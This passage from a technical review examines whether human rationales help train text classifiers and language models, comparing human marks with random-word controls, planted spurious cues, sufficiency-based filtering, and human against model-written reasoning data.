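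For BERT on the film reviews, the average F1 over the five losses was:

| Training reviews | No regularisation | Human marks | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, random words gave nearly as much improvement as human-marked words. Results varied widely between loss functions, with some favouring human marks and others random words. With 500 reviews, for example, models trained with squared error scored 0.92 on human marks and 0.80 on random words, but those trained with absolute error scored 0.81 and 0.92. Out-of-domain results were similar. After training on 500 film reviews with KL divergence, F1 on Yelp was 0.80 with human marks and 0.78 with random words, compared with 0.53 without regularisation. The penalty for spreading attention evenly made little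 difference.

The film reviews are a fairly weak test of human marks, however. With 500 reviews, the area under the ROC curve for attention against the human marks was 0.59 to 0.62 after training on human marks, and 0.56 to 0.61 after training on random words. The two kinds of training produced nearly the same attention, so similar accuracy is to be expected. The attention may have been so similar partly because the softmax targets are weak for long texts.

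SST is a better test because its sentences are short and training on human marks did shift the model's attention. With the full training set, agreement was 0.74 to 0.83 after training on human marks and 0.53 to 0.59 with random words. Yet the content of the marks made almost no difference to F1, which averaged 0.91 with human marks, 0.90 with random words and 0.89 without regularisation.

Other parts of the study are less useful. VAST has only 21 test texts, so one extra error changes the score noticeably. The table of BERT's results on HateXplain repeats the SST table digit for digit, which must be a mistake. Models trained on HateXplain and tested on other hate speech datasets scored, on average, about 0.01 higher with human marks than with random words. Several DeBERTa rows are identical for human marks and random words, so the BERT results are more trustworthy.

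The comparison with no regularisation also has a problem when the training set is small. Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. For BERT trained on 100 SST sentences without regularisation, the rate they selected was at least 200 times lower than the rates for the five losses. A model barely learns at that rate, so part of the apparent benefit of regularisation may come from a badly trained baseline. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between human marks and random words.

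#### The noise explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues think most of the gains come from noise. A small training set lets a model memorise individual texts, and an extra task unrelated to the labels makes this harder. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that a model could predict them only by memorising. BERT began to memorise the labels after about 100 training steps unless it was regularised, and the results of regularising with human marks and with random words looked similar.

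This shows that the penalty can hinder memorisation, but not that it improved accuracy on properly labelled texts by doing so. Still, reduced memorisation fits the other findings. Most of the gains appear in small training sets, where overfitting is worst. Herrewijnen and colleagues also measured word importance with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. Changes in attention did not produce corresponding changes in the SHAP scores, much as Ferreira and colleagues found with their global methods.

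Random targets do not always help, though. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe their control as unexplored, but Stacey and colleagues had already tried a similar one. When they shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.77% without regularisation to 89.50%. With 550,000 training pairs, BERT probably didn't need much protection from overfitting, so a meaningless target could only hurt its accuracy. Noise therefore can't explain why human marks helped in that setting. Meaningless marks also harmed a student model in experiments by Pruthi and colleagues.

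### Planted punctuation

In ordinary reviews, many words indicate the label, and a model can find them without help. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore created a spurious correlation to see whether the words humans marked would matter more. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews, changing full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in negative ones.

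They then tested each classifier on three versions of new reviews:

- **Planted:** the punctuation matches the label, as in training.
- **Clean:** the reviews are unaltered.
- **Reversed:** positive reviews have question marks and negative ones have exclamation marks.

A classifier that relies only on the punctuation would be almost perfect on the planted reviews and almost always wrong on the reversed ones. The random words in the control never included exclamation marks or question marks, so both kinds of regularisation could draw attention away from the planted cue. However, only the human marks directed attention to real evidence about the film.

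BERT scored at least 0.99 on the planted reviews in every case. The table shows F1 on clean reviews after training with 75% of the reviews altered. It also shows how well BERT's attention agreed with the human marks, measured by area under the ROC curve. Without regularisation, F1 was 0.55 and agreement was 0.49.

| Loss | F1, human marks | F1, random words | Agreement, human marks | Agreement, random words |
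|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Attention mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Order loss | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Human marks were far better than random words with three of the losses and slightly better with attention mass. With the order loss, random words did just as well. In the last two columns, human marks had a large advantage in F1 wherever they moved attention much further than random words did, and little or none elsewhere. Attending to the marked words may have improved F1, but the cause could also run the other way, since a classifier that has learned to recognise praise will attend to praise.

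The advantage shrank when fewer reviews were altered, because enough normal reviews remained for BERT to learn from the words. With 25% of reviews altered, BERT scored 0.89 on clean reviews without regularisation, 0.90 with squared error and human marks, and 0.86 with random words.

#### What the human marks did not fix

BERT's scores stayed close to zero on the reversed reviews. With 75% of the training reviews altered, the version trained with squared error and human marks scored 0.01, and every other version scored 0.00. Human marks had taught BERT to use the words when the planted punctuation was missing, but it still followed the punctuation whenever that was present, even if every word in the review indicated the opposite label.

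The small number of unaltered training reviews may explain why the marks still helped so much on clean reviews. With 75% of the 500 training reviews altered, the punctuation already gave the right label in 375, so the label error on those reviews did little to make BERT learn what the words meant. Only the other 125 required it to learn anything except the punctuation, and its F1 of 0.55 without regularisation is about what it achieved when trained on 100 ordinary reviews. The attention penalty pushed BERT to learn from the words in the altered reviews too.

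The model relied somewhat less on the cue when the cue was less reliable or the penalty was stronger. With 25% of reviews altered, the model trained with the squared-error penalty and human marks scored 0.27 on reversed reviews, compared with 0.09 for random words and 0.07 without regularisation. With 50% altered, raising λ improved the results on reversed reviews when the marks were human. However, editing a known cue out of the training data would be a better way to remove it. Marks are more useful against cues that nobody has noticed, but nobody can test whether the model still follows those cues.

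The punctuation misled DeBERTa less often. With 75% altered and no regularisation, it still scored 0.88 on clean reviews. Regularising with absolute error raised this to 0.94 with human marks and 0.93 with random words. On reversed reviews, the model scored 0.37 with human marks and 0.20 with random words, but the results varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion. A stronger model seems to benefit less from the marks.

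The BERT experiments also need to be repeated. The paper gives a standard deviation of zero for every score on clean reviews, although BERT's F1 varied by 0.16 between runs when it trained on 500 ordinary reviews. The differences in results between human marks and random words are large and mostly in the same direction, so the overall finding is probably right, but the exact figures may be wrong.

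### Noise or a tempting wrong cue

These results suggest that attention regularisation can help in two ways. It can prevent overfitting, and almost any choice of words works for this. It can also direct a model to real evidence when the model could fit the labels using something else, and then it matters which words people marked. The second effect could explain why human marks worked much better than random words on the planted data but hardly better on SST.

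Real datasets rarely contain a cue as simple and reliable as the planted punctuation. SNLI is a more natural test because its hypotheses often reveal the label. Stacey and colleagues didn't design their experiment to compare the two explanations, but their results can be used to do so. Models trained with human marks scored 0.7 points higher than models trained with shuffled marks on all SNLI test pairs. The difference was 1.3 points on SNLI-hard, where the hypothesis alone is misleading, and 1.9 and 2.0 points on the two parts of MNLI. The content of the marks mattered most where the shortcuts in the training data were least useful.

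The value of human marks doesn't depend only on whether the data contain a wrong cue. Human marks kept a small average advantage on ordinary reviews, and with the order loss, random words did as well as human marks even on the planted data. Most real datasets probably contain some misleading patterns, so the practical question is how strong they are. The fairness gains on HateXplain could be another case of human marks correcting such a pattern, if BERT had been treating the names of groups as signs of hate. But Mathew and colleagues had no random-word control, and Joshi and colleagues didn't either, so their out-of-domain gains could come from either effect.

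Nearly all this evidence comes from BERT and similar models, in which every word can attend to every other. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the method may work less well for models that attend only to earlier words, as most large language models do.

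## Whether a sufficient rationale is useful for training

Rationales take time to collect, so it would help to know in advance which datasets have marks that a model can learn from, and which marks to leave out. One possible test is sufficiency-accuracy, the share of texts that a model labels correctly when given only the rationale. Carton and colleagues suggested it in their study of six datasets, and Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tried it on three of those datasets in *What to Learn, and How*.

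### How much the marks could help

They trained BERT on full texts and then tested it on only the words people had marked.

| Dataset | Accuracy on full texts | Accuracy on human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

BERT did better on MultiRC when given only the sentences marked as rationales, so a model that learned to find those sentences by itself might gain up to six points. By the same test, FEVER's rationales offer almost no improvement, and e-SNLI's would make the model worse.

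The MultiRC average combines two opposite effects. About 26% of the rationales led BERT to the wrong answer, and it had answered 27% of those questions correctly from the full passage. These rationales lowered overall accuracy by about 7 points, so the other 74% must have raised it by about 13. In one example of a misleading rationale, the passage says that Mandy likes making pictures of flowers, and the model has to judge whether she likes "making pictures of baseball". The human rationale leaves out the part about flowers. Two of the study's models answered incorrectly from this rationale but correctly from the words they selected themselves.

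The predicted benefit of training on e-SNLI's rationales depends on which model is used to test them. When BERT was adapted by training on rationales as well as full texts, its accuracy on e-SNLI's rationales became almost perfect. Carton, Kanoria and Tan attribute this to the dataset's rules for marking rationales, which differ by label, so this more encouraging prediction is less trustworthy than the one from the unadapted model. On MultiRC, the adapted model still gave the wrong answer for more than 20% of the rationales.

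### Missing words and extra words

A model that picks its own rationales will make mistakes, so the researchers randomly altered the human rationales to see which mistakes matter. On MultiRC, dropping about 40% of the marked words eliminated the rationales' entire advantage over the full text. Adding the same number of unmarked words did much less damage. This makes sense for questions that need several sentences, because losing one can make the question unanswerable, while an extra sentence is only a distraction.

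In the other two datasets, even fewer omissions hurt accuracy. Among rationales from which BERT had predicted the right label, dropping about 10% of the words in FEVER, or about 3% in e-SNLI, was enough to make accuracy worse than on the full texts.

Extra words in a rationale can do more harm than missing words, as they did on e-SNLI for the BERT that had also trained on rationales. This fits the suspicion that the adapted model predicts the label from the pattern of marked words. Annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs, so adding a word from the premise breaks the pattern, while dropping some of the marked words does not.

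### Extracting a rationale before predicting

Carton, Kanoria and Tan then trained models to pick a rationale first and predict the label from it. The design uses two copies of BERT:

1. The extractor reads the whole text and gives each word a value between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep).
2. The predictor reads the text with the hidden words replaced by mask tokens, and predicts the label.

Training adjusts both copies together:

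total = label error + λ × average error in reproducing the human marks

As in UNIREX, hiding a word completely would stop the label error from correcting the extractor. During training, the predictor therefore receives a blend:

input for a word = a × word's representation + (1 − a) × mask token's representation

If the extractor gives "superb" a value of 0.9, the predictor receives mostly "superb" and a little of the mask token. If a slightly higher value would lower the label error, training can raise it. Random noise and a softmax function push the values towards 0 or 1.

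The researchers tried four modifications of this basic version. The first three make it less likely that the predictor will miss something important.

- Training penalises the extractor more for missing a marked word than for picking an unmarked one. The penalty for a marked word is one, three or five times as large.
- The extractor keeps or hides whole sentences. They did not try this on e-SNLI, where the texts are too short.
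- The predictor sees every word, with a tag that says whether the extractor considers it important.
- The extractor learns only from human rationales that lead the predictor to the right label, and ignores the others. The researchers call this selective supervision.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Extractor trained without human marks | Basic version with human marks | Best modified version | Gain over ordinary BERT |
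|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 71.2% | 3.1 points |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 91.5% | 1.3 points |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 0.4 points |

The gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. On MultiRC and e-SNLI, the basic version did worse than ordinary BERT, so imitating the marks as accurately as possible was not a good goal. The best MultiRC model found 78% of the marked words, compared with 53% for the basic version, but more than half of the words it picked were unmarked.

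The gains are largest on the datasets where human rationales had raised accuracy most, as the test predicted. However, three datasets would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The best models for FEVER and e-SNLI were also more accurate than ordinary BERT had been with the human rationales, so the test did not set a strict limit on accuracy.

The researchers also chose each best model from many variants. Combining the modifications with three values of λ gave 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI. The highest of 72 scores is likely to be partly due to luck, so the reported gains are probably somewhat inflated.

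A regression over all the variants is less prone to this problem. On MultiRC, the heavier penalty for omissions raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 points, whole sentences by 1.5 and tags by 1.2. On FEVER, the penalty and the tags each added less than a point, and on e-SNLI, tags reduced accuracy by a point. These figures compare the variants with each other, not with ordinary BERT, and the study has no version trained on random marks. They still suggest that the improvement on MultiRC was not just one lucky result.

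The tags have a drawback, since a predictor that receives every word can make its prediction without using the extractor's selection. But the best MultiRC variant without tags reached 71.0%, so the gain did not depend on giving the predictor the whole passage.

### Training only on the sufficient rationales

Selective supervision directly tests whether sufficient rationales are better to learn from, because if they are, ignoring the others should improve the model. It had no significant effect on MultiRC and reduced average accuracy by 0.6 points on FEVER and 3.2 points on e-SNLI.

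Selective supervision did not even make the extractor better at finding the sufficient rationales. On FEVER, the extractor's agreement with them (F1) fell from 79.0 to 61.2. Carton, Kanoria and Tan suggest that the extractor had too few marks left to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation on FEVER, where roughly nine in ten rationales are sufficient. Agreement may also have fallen because training no longer penalised the extractor for picking extra words in the texts whose marks were ignored. Only 41% of the words it picked were marked, compared with 84% for the best model without selective supervision. The two models may also differ in other settings, so selective supervision may not account for the whole difference.

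Filtering by sufficiency also gave inconsistent results on medical texts. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to read pathology reports and identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in. Specialists had highlighted the evidence, on average about 14 words in a report of nearly 600. The researchers added each highlighted passage to the training data as a separate text with the report's label, because using the highlights to guide the models' attention had worked less well in early tests.

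They scored sufficiency on the scale where 1 is best, and tried two cutoffs, keeping only the rationales that scored above 0.2 or only those above 0.817. The table shows F1 averaged over the 69 sites, which gives rare cancers as much weight as common ones. The second model has an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

| Added to 87,252 training reports | Number added | Basic model | Model with phrase attention |
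|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All rationales | 96,679 | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Rationales above 0.2 | 94,176 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Rationales above 0.817 | 80,950 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| More labelled reports | 96,679 | 0.611 | 0.625 |

Removing the least sufficient 3% of the rationales helped the basic model a little and made almost no difference to the other model. Both models did worse with the stricter filter than with this mild one. If more sufficient rationales were reliably better for training, the stricter filter should have worked at least as well, unless the loss of data outweighed the improvement in quality.

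Adding only a few rationales gave erratic results. The basic model's F1 for kidney cancer was 0.521 without rationales, and 0.522, 0.554 and 0.432 when 100, 500 and 1,000 were added for each of ten common cancers. With the mild filter, the scores were 0.518, 0.553 and 0.541, so filtering prevented the large drop at 1,000 but did not increase the gain at 500.

Sufficiency was also higher for cancers with more training reports, probably because the models were more confident about them. A filter based on sufficiency will therefore tend to discard rationales for rare cancers, even if the specialists marked them just as well.

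Labelling more reports worked better than adding any set of rationales, and Metzner and colleagues recommend it when accuracy is the goal. However, the comparison controlled for the number of added texts, not the time people spent producing them.

### Two tests of learning on fourteen tasks

Kamp and colleagues looked for a general relationship between sufficiency and learning. They trained four models of similar size, BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three times each on 14 versions of tasks from six datasets. For each task they measured contextual impact, their version of the sufficiency score. A value near zero means the rationale is sufficient.

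They then measured two kinds of learning. The first was whether a model could learn to identify the rationale words in new texts. Its score was the F1 for identifying these words, divided by the F1 from giving every word the more common of the two marks. The second was whether attention regularisation improved classification:

gain from regularisation = F1 with regularisation ÷ F1 without it

Their expectation was that rationales with a low contextual impact would do well on both measures.

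The tasks vary in how well their rationales represent human reasons. Eight come from datasets for grammar and names, where, for example, the label might be whether a sentence mentions a person and the rationale is that person's name. Two more tasks, on recognising arguments, use the parts of a sentence that annotators had already labelled as arguments, but for another purpose. The rationales for SST come from a rule. Only e-SNLI and the two versions of HateXplain use words that people marked as reasons for a label. On these three tasks, regularisation changed BERT's F1 by 1% or less.

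#### Where regularisation helped

Attention regularisation raised ModernBERT's average F1 in eight of the 14 tasks, Pythia's in seven, and BERT's and GPT-Neo's in six each. That is 27 gains in 56 combinations of model and task, but the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss for only about ten of them. About five of those were BERT's, three were Pythia's, two were ModernBERT's and none were GPT-Neo's. The other gains were too small or variable to rely on. The intervals are also rough, since they come from three runs.

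Regularisation helped BERT most in deciding whether a sentence makes an argument about a given topic, such as the minimum wage. On topics that had not occurred in training, it raised F1 by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics, it raised F1 by only 1%, from 0.81 to about 0.82. The marks may have led BERT to rely less on the vocabulary of particular topics and more on the wording of arguments in general. But the other three models did 3% to 7% worse on new topics with regularisation.

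#### Whether sufficiency predicted either kind of learning

Contextual impact did not correlate with how well the models identified rationale words. For regularisation, its rank correlation with BERT's gains was −0.49. Lower impact went with larger gains, as expected, but the correlation was not significant (p = 0.33). For the other models, the correlations were weak or absent.

These results show that sufficiency is not a reliable way to choose a dataset for training, but they don't rule out a moderate relationship. Kamp and colleagues reduced the 14 tasks to six for this analysis to keep the data points independent, and with six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

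The same rationales also scored differently with different models. Contextual impact was mostly positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, which tended to be more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. Training on the rationales did not make them more sufficient either. If the regularised models had learned to rely on the marked words, their contextual impact should have moved closer to zero, but it didn't.

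### Why high contextual impact goes with correct predictions

Kamp and colleagues also compared individual texts. They expected models to do better on texts with sufficient rationales, but found signs that they did worse. On new argument topics, the regularised BERT model correctly labelled 95% of the tenth of test texts with the highest contextual impact, but only 33% of the tenth with the lowest. On the HateXplain version where regularisation helped BERT least, the figures were 69% and 54%. Only BERT's figures are reliable, because the paper's text and table assign the other figures to different models.

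They conclude that a high contextual impact reflects the influence of the surrounding words, and that a low one says little about how informative a rationale is. But part of the link they found seems to follow from the formula:

contextual impact = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | rationale)

A text can have a high contextual impact only if the first probability is high, which usually means that the model labels the full text correctly. Suppose a classifier reads four positive reviews:

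| Review | p(positive), full text | p(positive), rationale | Contextual impact | Prediction from full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | correct |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | correct |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | wrong |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 | wrong |

In this example, the probability from the rationale is unrelated to whether the classifier labels the full review correctly. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 each occur once with a correct label and once with a wrong one. Yet the classifier correctly labels the review with the highest contextual impact and mislabels the one with the lowest. The correlation between contextual impact and correctness is 0.71, entirely because both depend on the full-text probability.

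With two labels, a contextual impact above 0.5 requires a full-text probability above 0.5, so the prediction must be right, while an impact below −0.5 requires a full-text probability below 0.5, so the prediction must be wrong. Kamp and colleagues report exactly these thresholds for BERT on the two-label argument task. Their regularised BERT is a separate model, so the formula doesn't determine its predictions, but it was trained on the same texts and probably agrees with the ordinary BERT on most of them.

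The definition may not explain the whole pattern. Where regularisation helped overall, it improved predictions most on texts with a high contextual impact, except with ModernBERT. This comparison is more informative because it measures the change between two models on the same texts. It suggests that marks can help even when they are not enough on their own to predict the label. A clearer test would group texts by the ordinary model's confidence in the correct label, then check whether, within each group, regularisation helps more when the rationale is sufficient.

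### Merging several people's marks

When several people mark the same text, researchers have to decide which marks to train on. They can use every word that any annotator marked (the merged rationale) or only the words that every annotator marked (the shared rationale). If one annotator marks "superb" and another marks "superb and moving", the merged rationale has three words and the shared rationale has one. Kamp and colleagues compared these options on HateXplain.

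The merged marks had a lower contextual impact for all four models, and mostly larger gains in both kinds of learning. The researchers conclude that including words on which annotators disagree is better. However, the lower contextual impact is to be expected, because a longer rationale leaves out less of the text.

The learning gains are also hard to compare because the starting scores differ. In the next table, the scores with regularisation are calculated from the reported starting scores and gains.

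| Model | Merged marks: F1 without → with regularisation | Shared marks: F1 without → with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Pythia | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.54 → 0.55 |

The models without regularisation are trained without the marks, so their scores in the two columns should differ only by chance. Pythia and ModernBERT happened to have lower baselines in the merged version, which left more room for improvement, but their final scores were slightly higher with the shared marks. The advantage of merging therefore seems to come from the lower baselines.

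The scores for identifying marked words have a similar problem. For BERT, the baseline F1 was 0.65 for merged marks and 0.86 for shared ones, so even perfect identification could improve the score for shared marks by only 16%. The actual gains were 15% for merged marks and 4% for shared ones, but each closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

Muscato and colleagues tested merging on HateXplain and on the Brazilian comments, with one training run for each setting. With attention regularisation, accuracy on HateXplain was 0.696 with the words that most annotators had marked (majority marks), 0.674 with merged marks and 0.659 with random words. On the Brazilian comments, accuracy was 0.904, 0.897 and 0.904, in the same order. With a second method, in which the model learns to predict hidden marks before it trains on the labels, majority and merged marks gave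 results within 0.003 of each other on both datasets.

Merging did have one benefit on HateXplain. With attention regularisation, a score for how well the model's probabilities matched the spread of the annotators' labels rose from 0.644 to 0.692. On the Brazilian comments, the score stayed at 0.877. Merged marks may therefore be more useful for a model meant to reflect disagreement than for one meant to predict the majority label, though a single run is weak evidence about either use.

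Some disagreements about labels would remain whichever words annotators marked. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain posts that some annotators called hateful and others offensive. Pairs of annotators who chose different labels overlapped in the words they marked about as much as pairs who chose the same label. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about the label, at least half of the words marked by either person were marked by both, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. They saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. A model can learn from these marks which words matter, but not which threshold to use.

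### Enough to predict, new to the model, and learnable

A sufficiency score measures whether a classifier can already use the marked words, so it can be a poor guide to what the classifier still has to learn. Suppose a positive review says "A proper banger with superb acting", and the classifier hasn't learned that "banger" is praise. It gives the full review a 0.90 probability of being positive because of "superb". If an annotator marked only "banger", the classifier might give that word alone a probability of 0.50, so the rationale's contextual impact would be 0.40. A filter could discard this rationale and keep one that marks "superb", even though the classifier already recognizes that word as praise and would learn nothing from it.

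The e-SNLI rationale "sits" and "laying" had very low sufficiency because RoBERTa still had to learn that the two words contradict each other. A low score can also mean that the annotator left out something essential, as in the question about Mandy. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and selective supervision treats both as bad rationales.

The marks add information only if the model can't already learn it without them. Metzner and colleagues trained the basic model on three versions of the pathology reports and tested it on full reports. Accuracy was 80.1% with the rationales alone, 88.1% with everything except the rationales, and 88.5% with the full reports. The rationales contained a lot of information about the diagnosis, but most of it was also available elsewhere in the report. They mattered slightly more for rare cancers, since removing them lowered the F1 averaged over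 all sites from 0.567 to 0.553.

Even new information is useful only if the training method can pass it on to the model. Pruthi and colleagues showed this with explanations for questions about Wikipedia passages. For the question of who plays Mabel's voice on *Gravity Falls*, the explanation links "mabel" in the question to "Mabel Pines" in the passage. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT either to attend to all the linked words or to attend from each linked phrase in the question to the phrase linked to it in the passage. The table shows F1 on new questions, which came without explanations.

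| Training questions | No explanations | Attend to the linked words | Attend from each phrase to its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.9 | 31.2 | 37.3 |
| 1,500 | 43.7 | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| 2,500 | 49.0 | 52.6 | 54.0 |

The explanations were the same in both cases, but turning them into a plain list of important words lost the information about which phrases belonged together. With 500 questions, this removed nearly three-quarters of the benefit.

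The benefit also shrank as the number of training questions grew. In a similar experiment with explanations written by another model, training on the links added 7.9 points with 250 questions, 2.9 points with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. With that many questions, BERT could presumably learn the links from the answers alone.

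## Human explanations in large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT, RoBERTa and other small classifiers. To train them on an explanation, researchers usually had to convert it into another form, such as target attention weights. Large language models can read an explanation directly and write their own. Researchers can therefore put explanations in the prompt, train a model to write them, or reward it for giving the same reasons as a person.

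### Explanations in prompts

A prompt can include a few solved examples before the question the model has to answer, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If the examples come with explanations, the model usually writes one for the new question too. Any gain in accuracy can then come from the explanations in the prompt or from working through the new question in writing.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested having the model write its explanation either before or after its answer. An explanation written after the answer can't affect it, so in that order only the explanations in the prompt can help.

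The researchers used 250 test questions from each of three datasets. The first has simple questions about invented people, such as who hangs out with a student, and each explanation consists of the two sentences needed for the answer. The second is a version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added. Its questions require facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. The third is e-SNLI, for which they used the annotators' explanations.

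The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of prompt without explanations. The first number is for explanations placed before the answer, and the second is for explanations placed after it.

| Model | Invented people | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −10.9 / −0.3 | +2.9 / −6.4 | −4.7 / −0.6 |
| GPT-3 | −2.4 / +1.8 | +5.0 / −0.4 | −2.9 / +5.4 |
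| InstructGPT | +3.7 / −1.2 | +5.0 / −1.7 | −15.0 / +2.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 / +9.1 | +4.7 / −0.5 | +6.5 / +0.3 |

Only text-davinci-002, the most accurate of the four models, gained accuracy on all three datasets, and it gained most when it explained before answering. When it answered first, including human-written explanations in the prompt changed its accuracy by half a point or less on the two datasets that had them. Its gains on those two datasets seem to come from writing out its reasoning before answering, although it had human-written examples to follow. Many of the smaller differences are probably noise, because accuracy often varied by several points with the choice of examples.

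These comparisons were against no explanation at all, so they don't show whether the reasons themselves mattered. Lampinen and colleagues had used stricter controls, including explanations with their words scrambled and explanations taken from other examples. The real explanations helped their largest model more than the controls did, so in that study it mattered that each explanation matched its example.

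The explanations that models wrote were often wrong. When InstructGPT explained before answering the questions about invented people, 73% of its explanations stated the facts correctly and 65% supported its answer. When it answered first, the answer and explanation were either both right or both wrong in about 90% of cases, so a false explanation suggested a wrong answer. Ye and Durrett automatically estimated how reliable each explanation was and used the estimates to adjust the model's predictions, which improved accuracy on all three datasets.

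Newer models seem to need the examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems. The prompts contained either traditional worked solutions or versions improved by another model. Adding noise to the solutions usually didn't lower accuracy much, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with noisy solutions. The models had probably already learned to solve such problems step by step, so they could ignore the examples.

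Examples may matter more for less familiar tasks. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), models judged how well articles reported clinical trials. With one example in the prompt, a human explanation led to higher accuracy than an automatically generated one. But the best results came from five examples with automatically generated explanations. Human explanations may be better individually, but models can explain more examples with little human effort.

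### Human and model-written solutions as training data

Developers can also fine-tune a model on worked solutions, so that it learns to write out its reasoning without examples in the prompt. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared solutions by people and models to the same 50 competition maths problems.

The human solvers were volunteers who had competed in mathematics themselves. They described their thinking in detail and revised their solutions in three further rounds:

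- The second version had labelled stages, including "But wait..." where an attempt ran into trouble.
- The third added simple special cases near the start.
- The fourth responded to a difference in order. A model might find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that a third equals them, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People usually write up a solution after they have found it, and often put the conclusion first.

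The model-written solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Du and colleagues generated 512 solutions to each problem and chose one with the right answer and a suitable length. They then fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each set of solutions and tested each resulting model on 256 new competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the accuracy of the most common answer.

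| Training solutions | Number | Average length in tokens | Single attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Human, fourth version, shortened by a model's editing | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not trained for long reasoning | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
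| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Training on the human solutions was hardly better than no training. The base model scored 5.4% on a single attempt with 20 of QwQ's solutions in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Revising the human solutions didn't help either, although each revision made them look more like a model's.

This comparison is well matched, since it used the same problems, base model and number of solutions, and the solutions were similar in length. But it doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because QwQ and the base model belong to the same family. QwQ's wording was probably more familiar to the base model. QwQ's solutions still worked when Du and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems, the correctness of the solutions and other factors. They suspect that the underlying structure of the text is what matters, and they don't rule out that better human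 solutions could work.

#### Wording that is familiar to the model

*Shape of Thought* (2025) gives more direct evidence about wording. Training on model-written solutions led to higher accuracy than training on correct human solutions, even when the model-written solutions had wrong final answers. Paraphrasing the human solutions in a style closer to the model's also improved results. Since the paraphrases were based on the same human solutions, the original wording must have been part of the problem.

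The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that paraphrases by a language model work better than the human-written originals, even though the paraphrases contain errors. It concludes that it is more important for training text to resemble what the model would write itself than to look correct.

The way fine-tuning works suggests a reason. It adjusts the model to make each token of the training text more probable:

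training error = sum over tokens of −ln p(token | earlier text)

A token adds 0.69 to the error if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Human solutions contain more wording to which the model gives a low probability, so much of the training may change how the model writes, with little effect on how well it solves problems.

Style is a new obstacle for human explanations, because an explanation can be correct, detailed and sufficient for a reader but still be poor training text. Paraphrasing takes little effort, so this obstacle may be easy to remove. These experiments also concern mathematical skill that the models already partly have, so they provide little evidence about explanations that contain new facts or rules.

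#### Rewarding the answer alone

Developers had begun to rely on model-written reasoning before most of these comparisons were made. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek used an internal version of its R1 model to generate training data for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. A model also wrote the responses for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and people checked that data.

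DeepSeek trained a related model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek gave it no written reasoning to imitate at this stage. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that the training rewarded correct final answers and ignored the content of the reasoning that led to them. Reasoning that reached the right answer by luck therefore earned the same reward as a sound argument.

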